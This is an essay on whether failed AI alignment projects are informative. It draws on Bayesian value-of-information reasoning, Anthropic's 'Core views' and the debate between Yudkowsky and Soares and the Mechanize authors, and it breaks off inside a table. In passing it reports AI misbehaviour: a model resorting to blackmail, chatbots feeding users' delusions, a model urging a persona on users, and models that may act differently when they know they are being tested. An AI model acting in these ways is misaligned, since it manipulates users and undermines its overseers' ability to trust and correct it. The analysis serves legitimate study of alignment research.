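# "Negative results are still informative" as a defence of AI alignment projects

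## What the defence claims

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people overseeing them. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained a language model on about 230,000 extra documents about AIs that choose the right action, to see whether the model would then behave better. Its behaviour did not meaningfully improve, and the team published these "early negative results" in the hope of prompting further research.

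The defence is that an alignment project is worth doing because even its failure would be informative. People who work on alignment, and people who fund it, often make this claim before the project starts. Whether it holds depends a good deal on the kind of failure and on who would act differently because of it.

A *null result* is a test that finds no effect, or no advantage over a *baseline*, the simpler method used for comparison. *Negative result* is the wider term for any finding that counts against a technique, and it covers null results, demonstrated harms and proofs that something cannot be done. In the midtraining experiment, Korbak's team prepared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version got documents about well-behaved AIs, one got documents about AIs that misbehave, and one got neither. All three then went through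 the same reasoning training, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the "good" and "bad" documents led to similar scores, and on tests in which the model carries out tasks as an agent, the averages for all three did not differ significantly. These chat and agent scores are a null result for the hypothesis that good examples lead to good behaviour in realistic settings.

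An *inconclusive result* comes from a test too weak or too flawed to tell a useful technique from a useless one. The line between null and inconclusive results is often blurry, as it is here. The team noted that about 340 million tokens (the word fragments on which a language model trains) might have been too few, that other kinds of document might work better, and that the documents might help more earlier in training. Each point concerns an *auxiliary assumption*, something other than the technique's merit that must hold for the test to be fair. The more doubtful these assumptions are, the less the failure counts against the technique. OpenAI's researchers said they "remain excited" about other varieties of the method, which may well be reasonable, but an enthusiast could have said the same after almost any null result.

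A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing a result, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. To use made-up numbers, a researcher might have a prior of 40 per cent that midtraining works in realistic settings, and a posterior of 25 per cent. The *default decision* is what a researcher, funder or company would have done if nobody had run the test. A result can make the posterior very different from the prior and still leave people making the default decision.

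### Four versions

The modest version of the defence is that failure rules out an approach, so that people and money can go elsewhere. Disappointing results have led at least one funder to offer money for alternatives. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals from a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 areas of technical safety research, with stars on the funder's favourites. One starred area was "alternatives to adversarial training". Adversarial training means finding inputs that make a model misbehave and training the model on them. The funder wanted alternatives because, with language models, the method "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities".

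A less clear-cut case on the same list is unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as facts about viruses that would help someone build a weapon. Open Philanthropy cited three papers whose experiments had shown that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information. It still kept the area open, without a star, and set applicants a stricter test, which required the information to stay out of reach even of an attacker who holds the model's internal weights. The failures therefore ruled out some methods and a lenient way of testing them, but not the goal. On a third topic, the funder suggested that someone check whether a published failure of adversarial training would replicate at all. What a negative result rules out is usually this limited and provisional.

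A more ambitious version of the defence holds that failure shows how hard alignment is in general. This requires a reason to generalise from one technique to others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines that link through risk analysis, since stacking several safeguards gives little protection if they break under the same conditions. It tentatively concludes that many failure modes are common to several alignment techniques, with notable variation between them. One technique's failure is a reason to expect less of another if it was caused by a weakness they share. Otherwise, it is mostly evidence about the technique that failed. Telling which case applies requires knowing *why* the technique failed, which a bare null result seldom shows.

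Timing also complicates the defence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that models had not yet reached the hard part of oversight, because people could still read through what the models were doing and understand it. If so, success on such models is weak evidence that alignment is easy. Failure looks more serious, because the technique has failed in an easier case, but only if its inventors meant it to work on models of that kind.

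Some people in the field go further and argue that finding out how hard alignment is may matter more than solving it. One way to make "how hard" precise is a ratio. On top goes the number of years humanity would need to build general AI if it waited until it was more than 95 per cent confident that the system was safe. Underneath goes the number of years it will take as things stand. A ratio near 1 means alignment is almost free, 1.1 to 1.5 means a real but tolerable delay, and 2 or more means that the safe route takes at least twice as long. Estimates cover this whole range. The argument then runs:

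- If the ratio is high and time is short, nobody will finish a solution in time. The useful thing is to discover this early and convince everyone else, because a long halt, which looks too drastic while people are unsure, becomes the only option left.
- If the ratio is low, developers can go ahead with more confidence and policy can concentrate on other dangers.
- Showing that a problem is hard may be a good deal easier than solving it.

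This is a strong argument, but it supports a different kind of project from the ones people usually use the defence for. Someone who set out to measure how hard alignment is would look for present-day experiments on which optimists and pessimists predict different outcomes, or would try to build small models that deceive their trainers. An ordinary attempt at a solution is a poor way to measure this. For example, a method that relies on human feedback may look fine until the model becomes more capable than the humans who give the feedback. The rate of progress on easier problems can be extrapolated to the harder ones only if the harder ones are of the same kind.

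The third version of the defence is that failure would supply the evidence that persuades companies and governments to slow down. One example is Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a smaller alignment research group. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026). The founders want to raise $100–150 million at first and pursue a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". They say they are trying partly to succeed and partly to exhibit obstacles that demonstrate that alignment is difficult. One of their reasons for staying outside the AI companies, labelled "We might need to yell", is that if they find only obstacles, they expect to be able to say so more loudly from outside.

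If a project can "exhibit" an obstacle, for example with a proof or a repeatable demonstration, a sceptical outsider can check it. A report that a team tried for three years and failed is much weaker evidence, since someone else might succeed. A project that hopes to warn the world therefore has to aim at finding such obstacles from the start, as Resolution claims to do, because failure alone may not produce them.

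The last version of the defence is that even if the technique fails, the team will have trained people and built tools and benchmarks that others can use. The most careful form of this argument is that work on a technique may still be useful even when its own users already believe it is insufficient for very powerful systems. Tools for inspecting a model's internals could become part of a better scheme that nobody has thought of yet. Training on human ratings doesn't solve alignment, but it is a step towards schemes in which an AI assists the human judge. A team that has run large experiments will also probably run the next ones better. But later breakthroughs can make this work obsolete, as deep learning did to much earlier research on computer vision and language. People may also be tempted to move from claiming that the work is useful practice to claiming that the technique might work.

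A failed project can produce trained staff and reusable code without its failure having informed anybody. A quick check is whether these benefits would also have arrived if the technique had worked. They would have, so they are products of competent work whatever its outcome, and the proper comparison is with the staff and code that a different project would have produced for the same money. They are a respectable reason to fund research, but that reason doesn't depend on failure being informative and would support nearly any well-run project equally.

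### Anthropic's "Core views"

The fullest published statement of the defence is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained its research strategy. It starts from uncertainty about how hard it will be to develop safe AI, and divides the possibilities, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model's training, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies much of the feedback by applying written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, AI safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced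 systems.

Anthropic gave itself a different job in each scenario. If making AI safe is easy, it would speed up beneficial uses and perhaps turn to policy. In the intermediate case, where it expected safety research to matter most, it would look for safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic case, it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could work to prevent dangerous AI. The research was meant to produce better techniques for making systems safe and better ways of measuring how safe they are. In the pessimistic case, the company wrote, the failure of the techniques "will be a key indicator that AI safety is insoluble", and the ways of measuring safety would make it possible to convince others.

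This argument is better than "we learn something either way" because it joins the claim about difficulty to the claim about warning and links each state of the world to a different action. It also rests on a portfolio of methods, which included attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, to have AIs help supervise other AIs, and to reward a model's process over its results. If such different methods all failed for related reasons, that would be much stronger evidence of difficulty than the failure of any one. Anthropic also made caution the default, saying it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

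A run of failed techniques is roughly what one should expect in two of the three scenarios, but only one of those warrants raising an alarm. Near the hard end of the intermediate range, most techniques also fail, and success depends on the one or two that work. Anthropic said that it could not guarantee the success of its current research, and called this "a fact of life for every research program". It did not say how many failures, of which kinds and over how long, would distinguish these two scenarios.

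A more serious objection comes from Anthropic's own warning that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case the techniques would not visibly fail, so the key warning sign would be missing when people most needed it. Anthropic said that if methods other than interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, produced models that seemed aligned on even very hard tests, this could mean a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. It said that telling the two apart seemed nearly impossible without interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it. If interpretability failed, the company would lose its best instrument for finding out which scenario it was in, but it would not have learned that safety is insoluble.

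Anthropic argued that some safety methods, including debate between AI systems, only work on large models, and that compelling evidence of danger from large models would probably require working with them. By this argument, a failed test on a small model would show little, so a project whose failure is informative includes building frontier systems. The company acknowledged that this risks accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. Anyone assessing this form of the defence has to weigh the information gained against that risk and the cost of salaries and computing.

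It would have helped to set a *stopping rule* before the result was known, specifying which outcome would end or redirect the project. The closest thing in the document is a plan to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met. How companies have actually responded to bad safety results is documented, but it is a separate question.

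### Publishing a null result and paying for one

People often confuse two claims about null results. One is that researchers should publish null results once they have them. The other is that a project deserves funding because a null result would be valuable.

Decent evidence supports publishing negative results. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, studied AI agents that do scientific research. One agent turned each failed attempt into a short structured record, and another had to explicitly accept or reject those records before proposing its next experiment. On a benchmark of scientific tasks and two problems in mathematical physics, agents with the records outperformed agents without them while using less computation. In the physics problems, they also solved some new tasks that every comparison system had failed. Records from one problem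 also helped with a different one. The setting is far from alignment research, but the results fit the usual reason for reporting failures, which other sciences have made a formal norm, that it helps others avoid the same dead ends.

Wang, though, took for granted that the failures already existed. The agents had produced them while trying to succeed, so the only choice left was whether to keep a record, which takes little effort. A funder deciding whether to start a project would have to pay for all of it, doesn't yet know the result, and could spend the money on something else. Suppose a technique that almost nobody expects to work would take two years to test and two weeks to write up. If it fails, most people's beliefs will barely change, and no default decision will change. The write-up might still be worth two weeks, since it could save a later team from repeating the test, but that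 would not justify the two years of testing.

To its credit, the midtraining team made only the more modest claim. It shared a null result and a list of what to try next. Funders of risky alignment research don't always need the defence either. When OpenAI explained its grant of about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, it spoke of supporting work that would matter even if today's dominant methods did not scale as expected. That is a bet on the new work succeeding if the usual methods fail, and it would make sense even if a failure of the new work taught nobody anything.

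## Probability and decision theory: when a null result has value

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a research team gives a new alignment technique a 30 per cent chance of working, where "working" means something definite, such as halving how often a model deceives its users. The team runs a strong test, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the technique works and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't, through luck or some flaw in the measurement. If the test produces a null result, how far should the team's confidence fall?

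Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{null})=\frac{P(\text{null}\mid\text{works})\,P(\text{works})}{P(\text{null}\mid\text{works})\,P(\text{works})+P(\text{null}\mid\text{doesn't})\,P(\text{doesn't})}=\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.9\times0.7}\approx0.09$$

Among a hundred such techniques, 30 work, and the test misses six of those. The other 70 don't work, and 63 of those correctly give a null result. That makes 69 null results, six of which, or about 9 per cent, come from techniques that work.

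A weak test might succeed only 30 per cent of the time when the technique works and, as before, 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. It would miss 21 of the 30 working techniques. Those 21 would be among 84 null results, so a team that pays for this test and gets a null result lowers its probability that the technique works only from 30 to 25 per cent.

The difference between the two tests is clearest when expressed as odds. The prior odds that the technique works are 3 to 7. A null result from the strong test multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and one from the weak test multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the multiplier were 1, a null result would be equally likely whether or not the technique worked, so it should not change anyone's mind. Tests of alignment techniques often resemble the weak one, because a bug or an unsuitable task can hide a real effect.

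### From beliefs to decisions

A change of belief isn't worth anything to a funder by itself. To calculate its value, suppose that continuing with the technique costs 1 (a million pounds, say) and returns 5 if the technique works and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of success is $p$, the expected gain from continuing is $5p-1$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.20. At the prior of 0.30, the expected gain is 0.50, so the default decision is to continue.

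The strong test succeeds 31 per cent of the time. The team's confidence then rises to 77 per cent and the team continues, as it would have without the test. The other 69 per cent of the time, the result is null and confidence falls to about 9 per cent. Continuing would then lose 0.57 on average, so the team stops. The *value of information*, meaning the expected gain from deciding with the result rather than without it, is therefore 0.69 × 0.57, or 0.39. All of it comes from the null result, because only that result changes the team's decision.

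The defence is about as strong as it gets when a team can say, "We are going to put a million pounds into this unless the test fails." That team could justifiably call a failure informative.

The weak test is worth nothing here because the team continues either way, with 56 per cent confidence after a success and 25 per cent after a null result. The test can do harm if people misread it. Suppose the team mistakes it for a strong test, sees a null result, believes that the technique's chances have dropped to 9 per cent, and stops. It has abandoned something that was still worth 0.25 on average. This will happen 84 per cent of the time, so running the test makes the team worse off by 0.21 on average. If everyone recognises that the result is inconclusive, the team loses only the resources used to run the test.

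If the prior is lowered to 0.10, the default decision becomes to stop, since continuing would lose 0.50 on average. A null result from the strong test, which is 83 per cent likely, lowers the probability from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the team stops, as it would have done without the test. A success raises the probability to 47 per cent, and the team continues when it would otherwise have stopped. The strong test is worth 0.23, all of it from the possibility of success.

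For the strong test, the whole range looks like this:

| Prior | Default decision | Posterior after success | Posterior after null | Value of the test | Result that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | stop | 14% | 0.5% | 0 | neither |
| 10% | stop | 47% | 2% | 0.23 | success |
| 30% | continue | 77% | 9% | 0.39 | null |
| 50% | continue | 89% | 18% | 0.05 | null |
| 60% | continue | 92% | 25% | 0 | neither |

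With these payoffs, a null result has decision value only for priors between 20 and about 53 per cent. In the bottom row, a null result lowers confidence by 35 percentage points, more than in any other row, but has no decision value because a technique with a 25 per cent chance of working still justifies its cost. Researchers who say "we learned a great deal from that failure" may be right that their beliefs changed, yet be unable to tell a funder what anyone did differently as a result.

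The test is worth most, 0.56, when the prior is exactly 20 per cent and the team has no idea whether to go on.

### Long shots

People tend to use this defence when a project will probably fail, but it helps least there because the default decision is already to stop. The reason to test a long shot is that it might succeed, and that can be a good reason (0.23 is a respectable figure in this example). But if a funder thinks the chance of success is too small to justify the cost, the prospect of an informative failure shouldn't change their decision. Failure is most informative for approaches that people would otherwise pursue, such as a method that a company is about to rely on.

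One reply is that research proceeds by elimination, so each dead end brings the answer closer. In the version most favourable to this reply, exactly one of 20 equally likely candidate techniques works, so each has a 5 per cent chance of being the one. If a project eliminates one candidate completely, the chance for each of the remaining 19 rises to 1/19, or 5.26 per cent. With the strong test, which can miss a working technique, it rises only to 5.20 per cent. At the payoffs above, nobody would back any of these techniques either before or after the failure.

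The defence works for long campaigns. If exactly one of 20 equally promising techniques works, ruling out 16 leaves the other four with a 25 per cent chance each, which makes all of them worth backing. A funder who commits to the whole series can count the failures as progress, provided that the tests are cheap and the list is complete. In alignment research, it is hard to see how anyone would know that the list is complete. If it is possible that none of the 20 works, each failure makes that outcome more likely, and if the techniques share a weakness, one failure can lower the chances of the rest.

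A better argument for testing long shots is that someone else may not see them as long shots. Suppose a funder gives a technique a 10 per cent chance of working, while an AI company gives it 40 per cent and plans to rely on it. By the funder's estimate, the company will lose 0.50 on average. If the funder pays for the strong test and the company accepts the result, a null result lowers the company's estimate to 13 per cent, and it drops the plan. Using the funder's probabilities, the test is worth 0.73 to the two together, all of it from the null result. That is almost twice what the same test is worth to the team with a prior of 30 per cent.

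The defence can work even for a project that its own backers expect to fail, if they can name people who expect it to succeed and who would accept the test as fair and change their plans after a negative result. This assumes a lot about how companies behave.

### Free evidence never hurts

The most general support for the defence is the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that making a free observation before choosing never gives a worse expected result than choosing straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof. Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. In Ayer's example, someone betting on a horse called Eclipse can work out its chances from the jockey's name alone, or from the jockey and many other facts. On the view of probability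 that Ayer was criticising, both answers are correct, each relative to its own evidence.

The proof is short. Write $f(j,k)$ for the contribution to expected value from taking act $j$ when the experiment gives result $k$, weighted by the probability of that result. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately. Someone who doesn't look has to pick one act for all of them. Hence

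$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

In the 30 per cent example, continuing contributes 0.89 when the strong test succeeds and −0.39 when the result is null, while stopping contributes 0 either way. If the team looks at the result first, it can continue after a success and stop after a null, for a total of 0.89. Without looking, it must choose between continuing regardless, which is worth 0.50, and stopping regardless, which is worth 0. The difference is again 0.39. Looking and not looking have equal value when the same act is best whatever the experiment shows, which is why the weak test was worth nothing.

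Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished until long after his death, and Torsell traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one of Hosiasson's examples of choice under uncertainty, a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, and the trip is worthwhile only if the weather is fine. A free forecast can't leave him worse off, on average, and it helps him only if some forecast would change his plans.

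This supports the defence in one respect. A failure can be one of the results that make an experiment valuable, and the theorem doesn't require the experimenter to know beforehand which result will be useful. But it assumes that gathering the evidence takes no resources, that the experimenter updates correctly and acts on the update (the team that misread the weak test did neither properly), and that making the observation doesn't itself affect how things turn out. Nearly every alignment experiment violates the first assumption, and one that requires building a more dangerous model may violate the last.

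Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem cannot help anyone choose between projects, because every project has a value of information of at least zero, including an experiment on whether the technique works better on Tuesdays. Read literally, "We will learn something either way" is likewise true of any experiment.

Ranking projects requires knowing the size of the gain. Ronald Howard, an engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, showed how to calculate it in a 1966 paper. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells his main example. A construction company is bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and it can't see the other bids. Leaving law and morals aside, how much should the company pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid?

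The company should pay at most its expected profit with the spy's report minus its expected profit without it. Suppose its building costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without the report, the company's best bid is 1.25, which wins three times in eight and gives an expected profit of about 0.28. If the company knows the lowest rival bid, it can go just below that whenever it expects to profit at that price. This doubles its expected profit to about 0.56, so the report is worth up to 0.28.

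Now suppose that, instead of the spy, an engineer could tell the company exactly what the building work will cost. This would remove all uncertainty about one of the two unknowns but raise expected profit by only about 0.01, because knowing the cost would rarely lead the company to make a very different bid. The spy's information is worth 27 times as much. In Howard's approach, the value of research therefore depends on how much it improves decisions, not on how much uncertainty it removes.

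The same calculation gives the maximum value of any test. If the team with a prior of 30 per cent could find out for certain whether the technique works, it would continue only if it does, for an expected gain of 1.20. That is 0.70 more than it gets by continuing blindly, so no experiment on this question is worth more than 0.70 to this team. If the strong test costs 0.50, the team should skip it, even though a null result would be informative. If a strong test of the 10 per cent technique costs only 0.05, it is worth more than four times its cost and should come first, even though a null result would be useless in that case. The choice between projects depends on the cost of each test and what else the money could buy, neither of which the defence addresses.

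### Why failure and success can't both be good news for an agenda

Before the strong test, the team can list where its confidence might end up: 77 per cent with probability 0.31, and about 9 per cent with probability 0.69. The average is

$$0.31\times0.774+0.69\times0.087=0.30$$

which is the prior. This is not a coincidence. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is, always equals the prior. Textbooks call this the law of iterated expectations. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* has the name that people in AI safety use, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, coined in 2007.

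If success would raise confidence in a claim, failure must lower it, and the less likely result must change it more. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 about inquisitors who broke this rule. They took a wicked life as proof of the accused's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because they held that witches take care to appear virtuous.

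Research teams rarely do anything so crude, but their claim can change between the proposal and the report. A team may propose a project by arguing that success would show its approach is promising, then conclude from a null result that the problem is deeper than anyone thought and the approach is needed more than ever. Each statement may be reasonable on its own, because the first is about whether the technique works and the second is about how hard alignment is. But the rule also applies to the second claim.

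Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment is very hard or only moderately hard, and that a given technique would fail 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. A failure raises the probability of "very hard" from 50 to 60 per cent, while a success lowers it from 50 to 20 per cent. Anyone who plans to present failure as evidence of difficulty must therefore also present success as evidence of ease, and accept a larger shift in that direction because success was less expected. A team that raises funds on the grounds that alignment is hard has to accept that success would weaken its appeal.

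The two results also cannot both improve the case for the same next step. Like the probability, the expected return from continuing must have the same weighted average after the test as its value before. In the example, it is 0.50 before the test and either 2.87 or −0.57 afterwards, which average to 0.50 when weighted by their probabilities. Both results may still be useful, as the previous calculations showed, because the team can choose a different action after each. The defence is sound if it means that either result will help the team decide what to do, but not if it means that the project should get more funding whatever the result.

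The rule also limits how much anyone can learn from a failure they expected. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how many people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried when a new model such as GPT-4 improves on the last one. He granted that this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, but if they had expected it, they should have been more worried already. Likewise, a team that is all but certain its technique will fail should already hold nearly all of the pessimism that the failure would justify. If the team announced afterwards that the failure had transformed its view of the problem, that would suggest it hadn't expected to fail.

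### When a null result shifts beliefs more than a success

Abadie (2018) argued in *On Statistical Non-Significance*, the working paper behind his 2020 article, that under common conditions a statistically non-significant finding is more informative than a significant one, though scientists often treat only significant findings as informative.

Abadie, an economist at MIT, calls a result informative if it can substantially change what readers believe over a wide range of possible effect sizes. His readers are Bayesians with a prior over the size of some effect, and they learn from a journal only whether a test of "the effect is zero" came out significant. In his simplest case, the prior is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the researcher takes ten measurements, each with a random error of standard deviation 1. Before seeing any data, a reader should put the probability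 of a significant result at about 70 per cent.

A significant result is therefore the expected one, and it changes beliefs little. It makes an effect of size 1, the centre of the prior, about 25% more plausible. A non-significant result makes that effect less than 40% as plausible as before, and makes effects close to zero more than three times as plausible.

With more data the contrast becomes extreme. Abadie's general result needs two main assumptions:

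- The test is powerful enough that, as the sample grows, it will eventually detect any effect that isn't exactly zero.
- The reader's prior is smooth around zero, so that effects near zero are possible but no special lump of probability sits on "exactly zero".

Under these conditions, a significant result is nearly certain whatever the effect is, so it rules out only a tiny region around zero and leaves the rest of the prior unchanged. A non-significant result would be very surprising and would concentrate almost all belief near zero.

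The second assumption matters a great deal for alignment. It suits the average effect of an anti-poverty programme, to take his own example, which almost certainly does something, if only a little. It suits alignment techniques less well, because a technique may easily do nothing at all. Abadie also worked out what happens when the reader gives a definite probability $q$ to an effect of exactly zero. In large samples, a significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold then multiplies the probability of every non-zero effect by

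$$\frac{1}{0.05\,q+(1-q)}$$

The multiplier reaches 2 only if $q$ is at least 0.526. Stricter significance thresholds hardly lower that minimum, since even at 0.5 per cent $q$ has to be above one half. With $q$ at 0.7, as for the technique with a 30 per cent chance of working, the multiplier is about 3, so a significant result raises the probability of a real effect from 30 to 90 per cent. A non-significant result still lowers it towards zero. Both results are therefore very informative, whereas under a smooth prior the significant one was nearly uninformative.

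The reason is conservation of expected evidence, which requires the less likely result to move beliefs further. In the running example, with the strong test and a prior of 30 per cent, a success raises confidence by 47 points and a null result lowers it by 21, so the success is more informative. The null result moves beliefs further only when the prior is above 57 per cent, but it changes the decision only when the prior is between 20 and 53 per cent. Different payoffs would make these ranges overlap, but the example shows that a null result can be informative in one sense without being informative in the other. Abadie's results concern only beliefs. They support his recommendation to report null results prominently, but they don't show that an experiment likely to produce one is worth its cost.

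How informative a null result is depends on the power of the test. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026), a paper on research in finance, argues that the field guards closely against false positives but seldom checks whether its null claims are informative. It says the strength of the evidence for "X has no effect on Y" depends largely on which other values the data also failed to reject. Suppose an alignment team finds no significant reduction in deceptive answers. If its data are compatible only with changes of one or two percentage points, that is strong evidence against a useful effect. If they are also compatible with a reduction of 30 points, the team has learned very little. A reader who sees only "no significant difference" can't tell which result the team got.

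In Abadie's bell-curve model, readers who know the size of the test statistic, not just whether it crossed the threshold, can recover everything the data show. He also considered replacing the null hypothesis "the effect is zero" with "the effect is smaller than some amount $\delta$". If $\delta$ is large, both results are informative even in very large samples, since rejecting the null rules out small effects and failing to reject it rules out large ones. This test also seems more sensible for alignment, where hardly anybody cares whether a safety technique's effect is exactly zero, but many people care whether it is big enough to rely on.

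### Pessimists and the charge of unfalsifiability

Conservation of expected evidence applies equally to people who expect alignment to fail and people who hope to solve it. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Two months later the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, replied with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could count against.

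One objection from Barnett and colleagues is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives because its makers trained it repeatedly until it produced friendly text. Barnett and colleagues respond that one could doubt anyone's friendliness in this way. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but they argue that the poisoning theory is implausible without some specific sign of murderous intent.

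Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from present-day systems when those systems misbehave. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of incident, including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drew users into delusions. They say the list looks just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues think these behaviours look human, if anything, and don't suggest alien motives. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to every apparent challenge over the years by saying that their theory was compatible with it all along.

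In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply to that essay, S.K. argues that models' good behaviour should count for little. No existing model could survive without human help or take over, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. The most advanced models are also probably aware when people are testing them. On this view, we would see no rebellion whether the models' motives were good or bad.

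This is a legitimate Bayesian argument. If good behaviour is equally likely under both theories, observing it should change nobody's mind, and the cookie comparison doesn't refute that. Most people think their co-worker is harmless because poisoners are very rare, which is a matter of the prior, and the cookies add almost no evidence. The two camps disagree about the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares think they have theoretical reasons for setting it high, and the founders of Mechanize think those reasons are poor. In one section of their essay, they argue that training a network is quite unlike evolution, an analogy the book relies on. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay made a point similar to the Bayesian one, arguing that many of the relevant behaviours won't appear until systems are very capable, and that structural arguments are valid evidence in the meantime.

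But if good behaviour isn't evidence either way, because models would act much the same whether or not alignment is hopeless, then bad behaviour isn't evidence either, and the incidents in the appendix can't support the book. If the incidents do support it, then their absence would have counted against it, and probably by more. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic theory a 50 per cent chance of being true, and thinks that a year with some alarming incident is 95 per cent likely if the theory is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false. An incident would raise the theory's probability to 54 per cent, and a year without one would lower it to 20 per cent. Pessimists can say that they expected failures and that each one changes their view only slightly, but they can't also claim that a year without any would have changed it only slightly.

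S.K. partly escapes this by separating two claims. The first is that training gives models strange drives. S.K. offers evidence for this, such as the spiral-obsessed persona that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed and urged on its users. The second is that powerful models would act on such drives against humans, and the behaviour of weak models shows little about that. This position is consistent and leaves the first claim open to refutation. S.K. also reports a result that could count slightly against the first claim. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers didn't train it to flatter people, did best in one investigation of chatbots that feed users' delusions, which fits the view that developers get roughly what they train for.

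The same rule applies to the critics. Barnett and colleagues cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them. If each more controllable model supports this claim, each less controllable one must count against it. The forum commenter complained that sceptics dismiss demonstrations of worrying behaviour as contrived or toy experiments. That criticism is sometimes right, but a sceptic who would make it of every such experiment has made the optimistic theory as immune to evidence as the pessimistic one.

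Pessimists can count a failed alignment project as support for their view only if they would have counted its success as evidence against it. Many would dismiss a success as mere politeness that will vanish once models are powerful enough. They may be right about a particular technique, but then its failure was uninformative too, since a test that can't distinguish deep alignment from shallow when the technique succeeds is unlikely to do so when it fails. The remedy is to state, before the result is in, what success would not be superficial and how much it would lower one's estimate of the danger. Very few people on either side have published such a figure.

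## What a failed test refutes, and what a proof refutes

Around the turn of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. To predict what an experiment will show, a physicist combines the hypothesis with many other beliefs about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

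For an alignment experiment, let $H$ be the claim that the technique works, $A_1$ to $A_n$ the auxiliary assumptions, and $O$ the success that the team predicted. Then

$$(H\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)\rightarrow O,\qquad \neg O\qquad\therefore\qquad \neg H\vee\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_n$$

In words, if the success doesn't come, either the technique doesn't work or at least one of the assumptions is false.

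Duhem's best-known example was a dispute about light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the theory that light is a wave implied the reverse. Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this result refuted the whole set of beliefs from which Newton's followers had derived their prediction, not the particle theory by itself, and that physicists who cared enough could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

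The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in 1951, which is why philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis. Quine held that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Larry Laudan answered in 1990 that this may be psychologically possible, but nobody had shown that it is always reasonable. Quine's defenders can reply that standards of reasonableness are also open to revision. This is a problem for a general theory of knowledge, but it matters less to alignment researchers, who can often check whether a particular excuse for a failed test is true.

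### What a safety test takes for granted

When a machine-learning experiment on a safety technique fails, supporters of the technique can usually blame one of six assumptions.

| Assumption | How a useful technique could still fail | Check that removes the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | A bug weakens the technique or corrupts the score | Run the same code where the right answer is known; have a second team rewrite it |
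| Adequate tuning | The team chose poor training settings | Fix the search budget beforehand, give the technique and the baseline equal shares, and plot the best score against the number of settings tried |
| Enough scale | The model or the dataset was too small | Repeat the test at several sizes and see whether the results improve |
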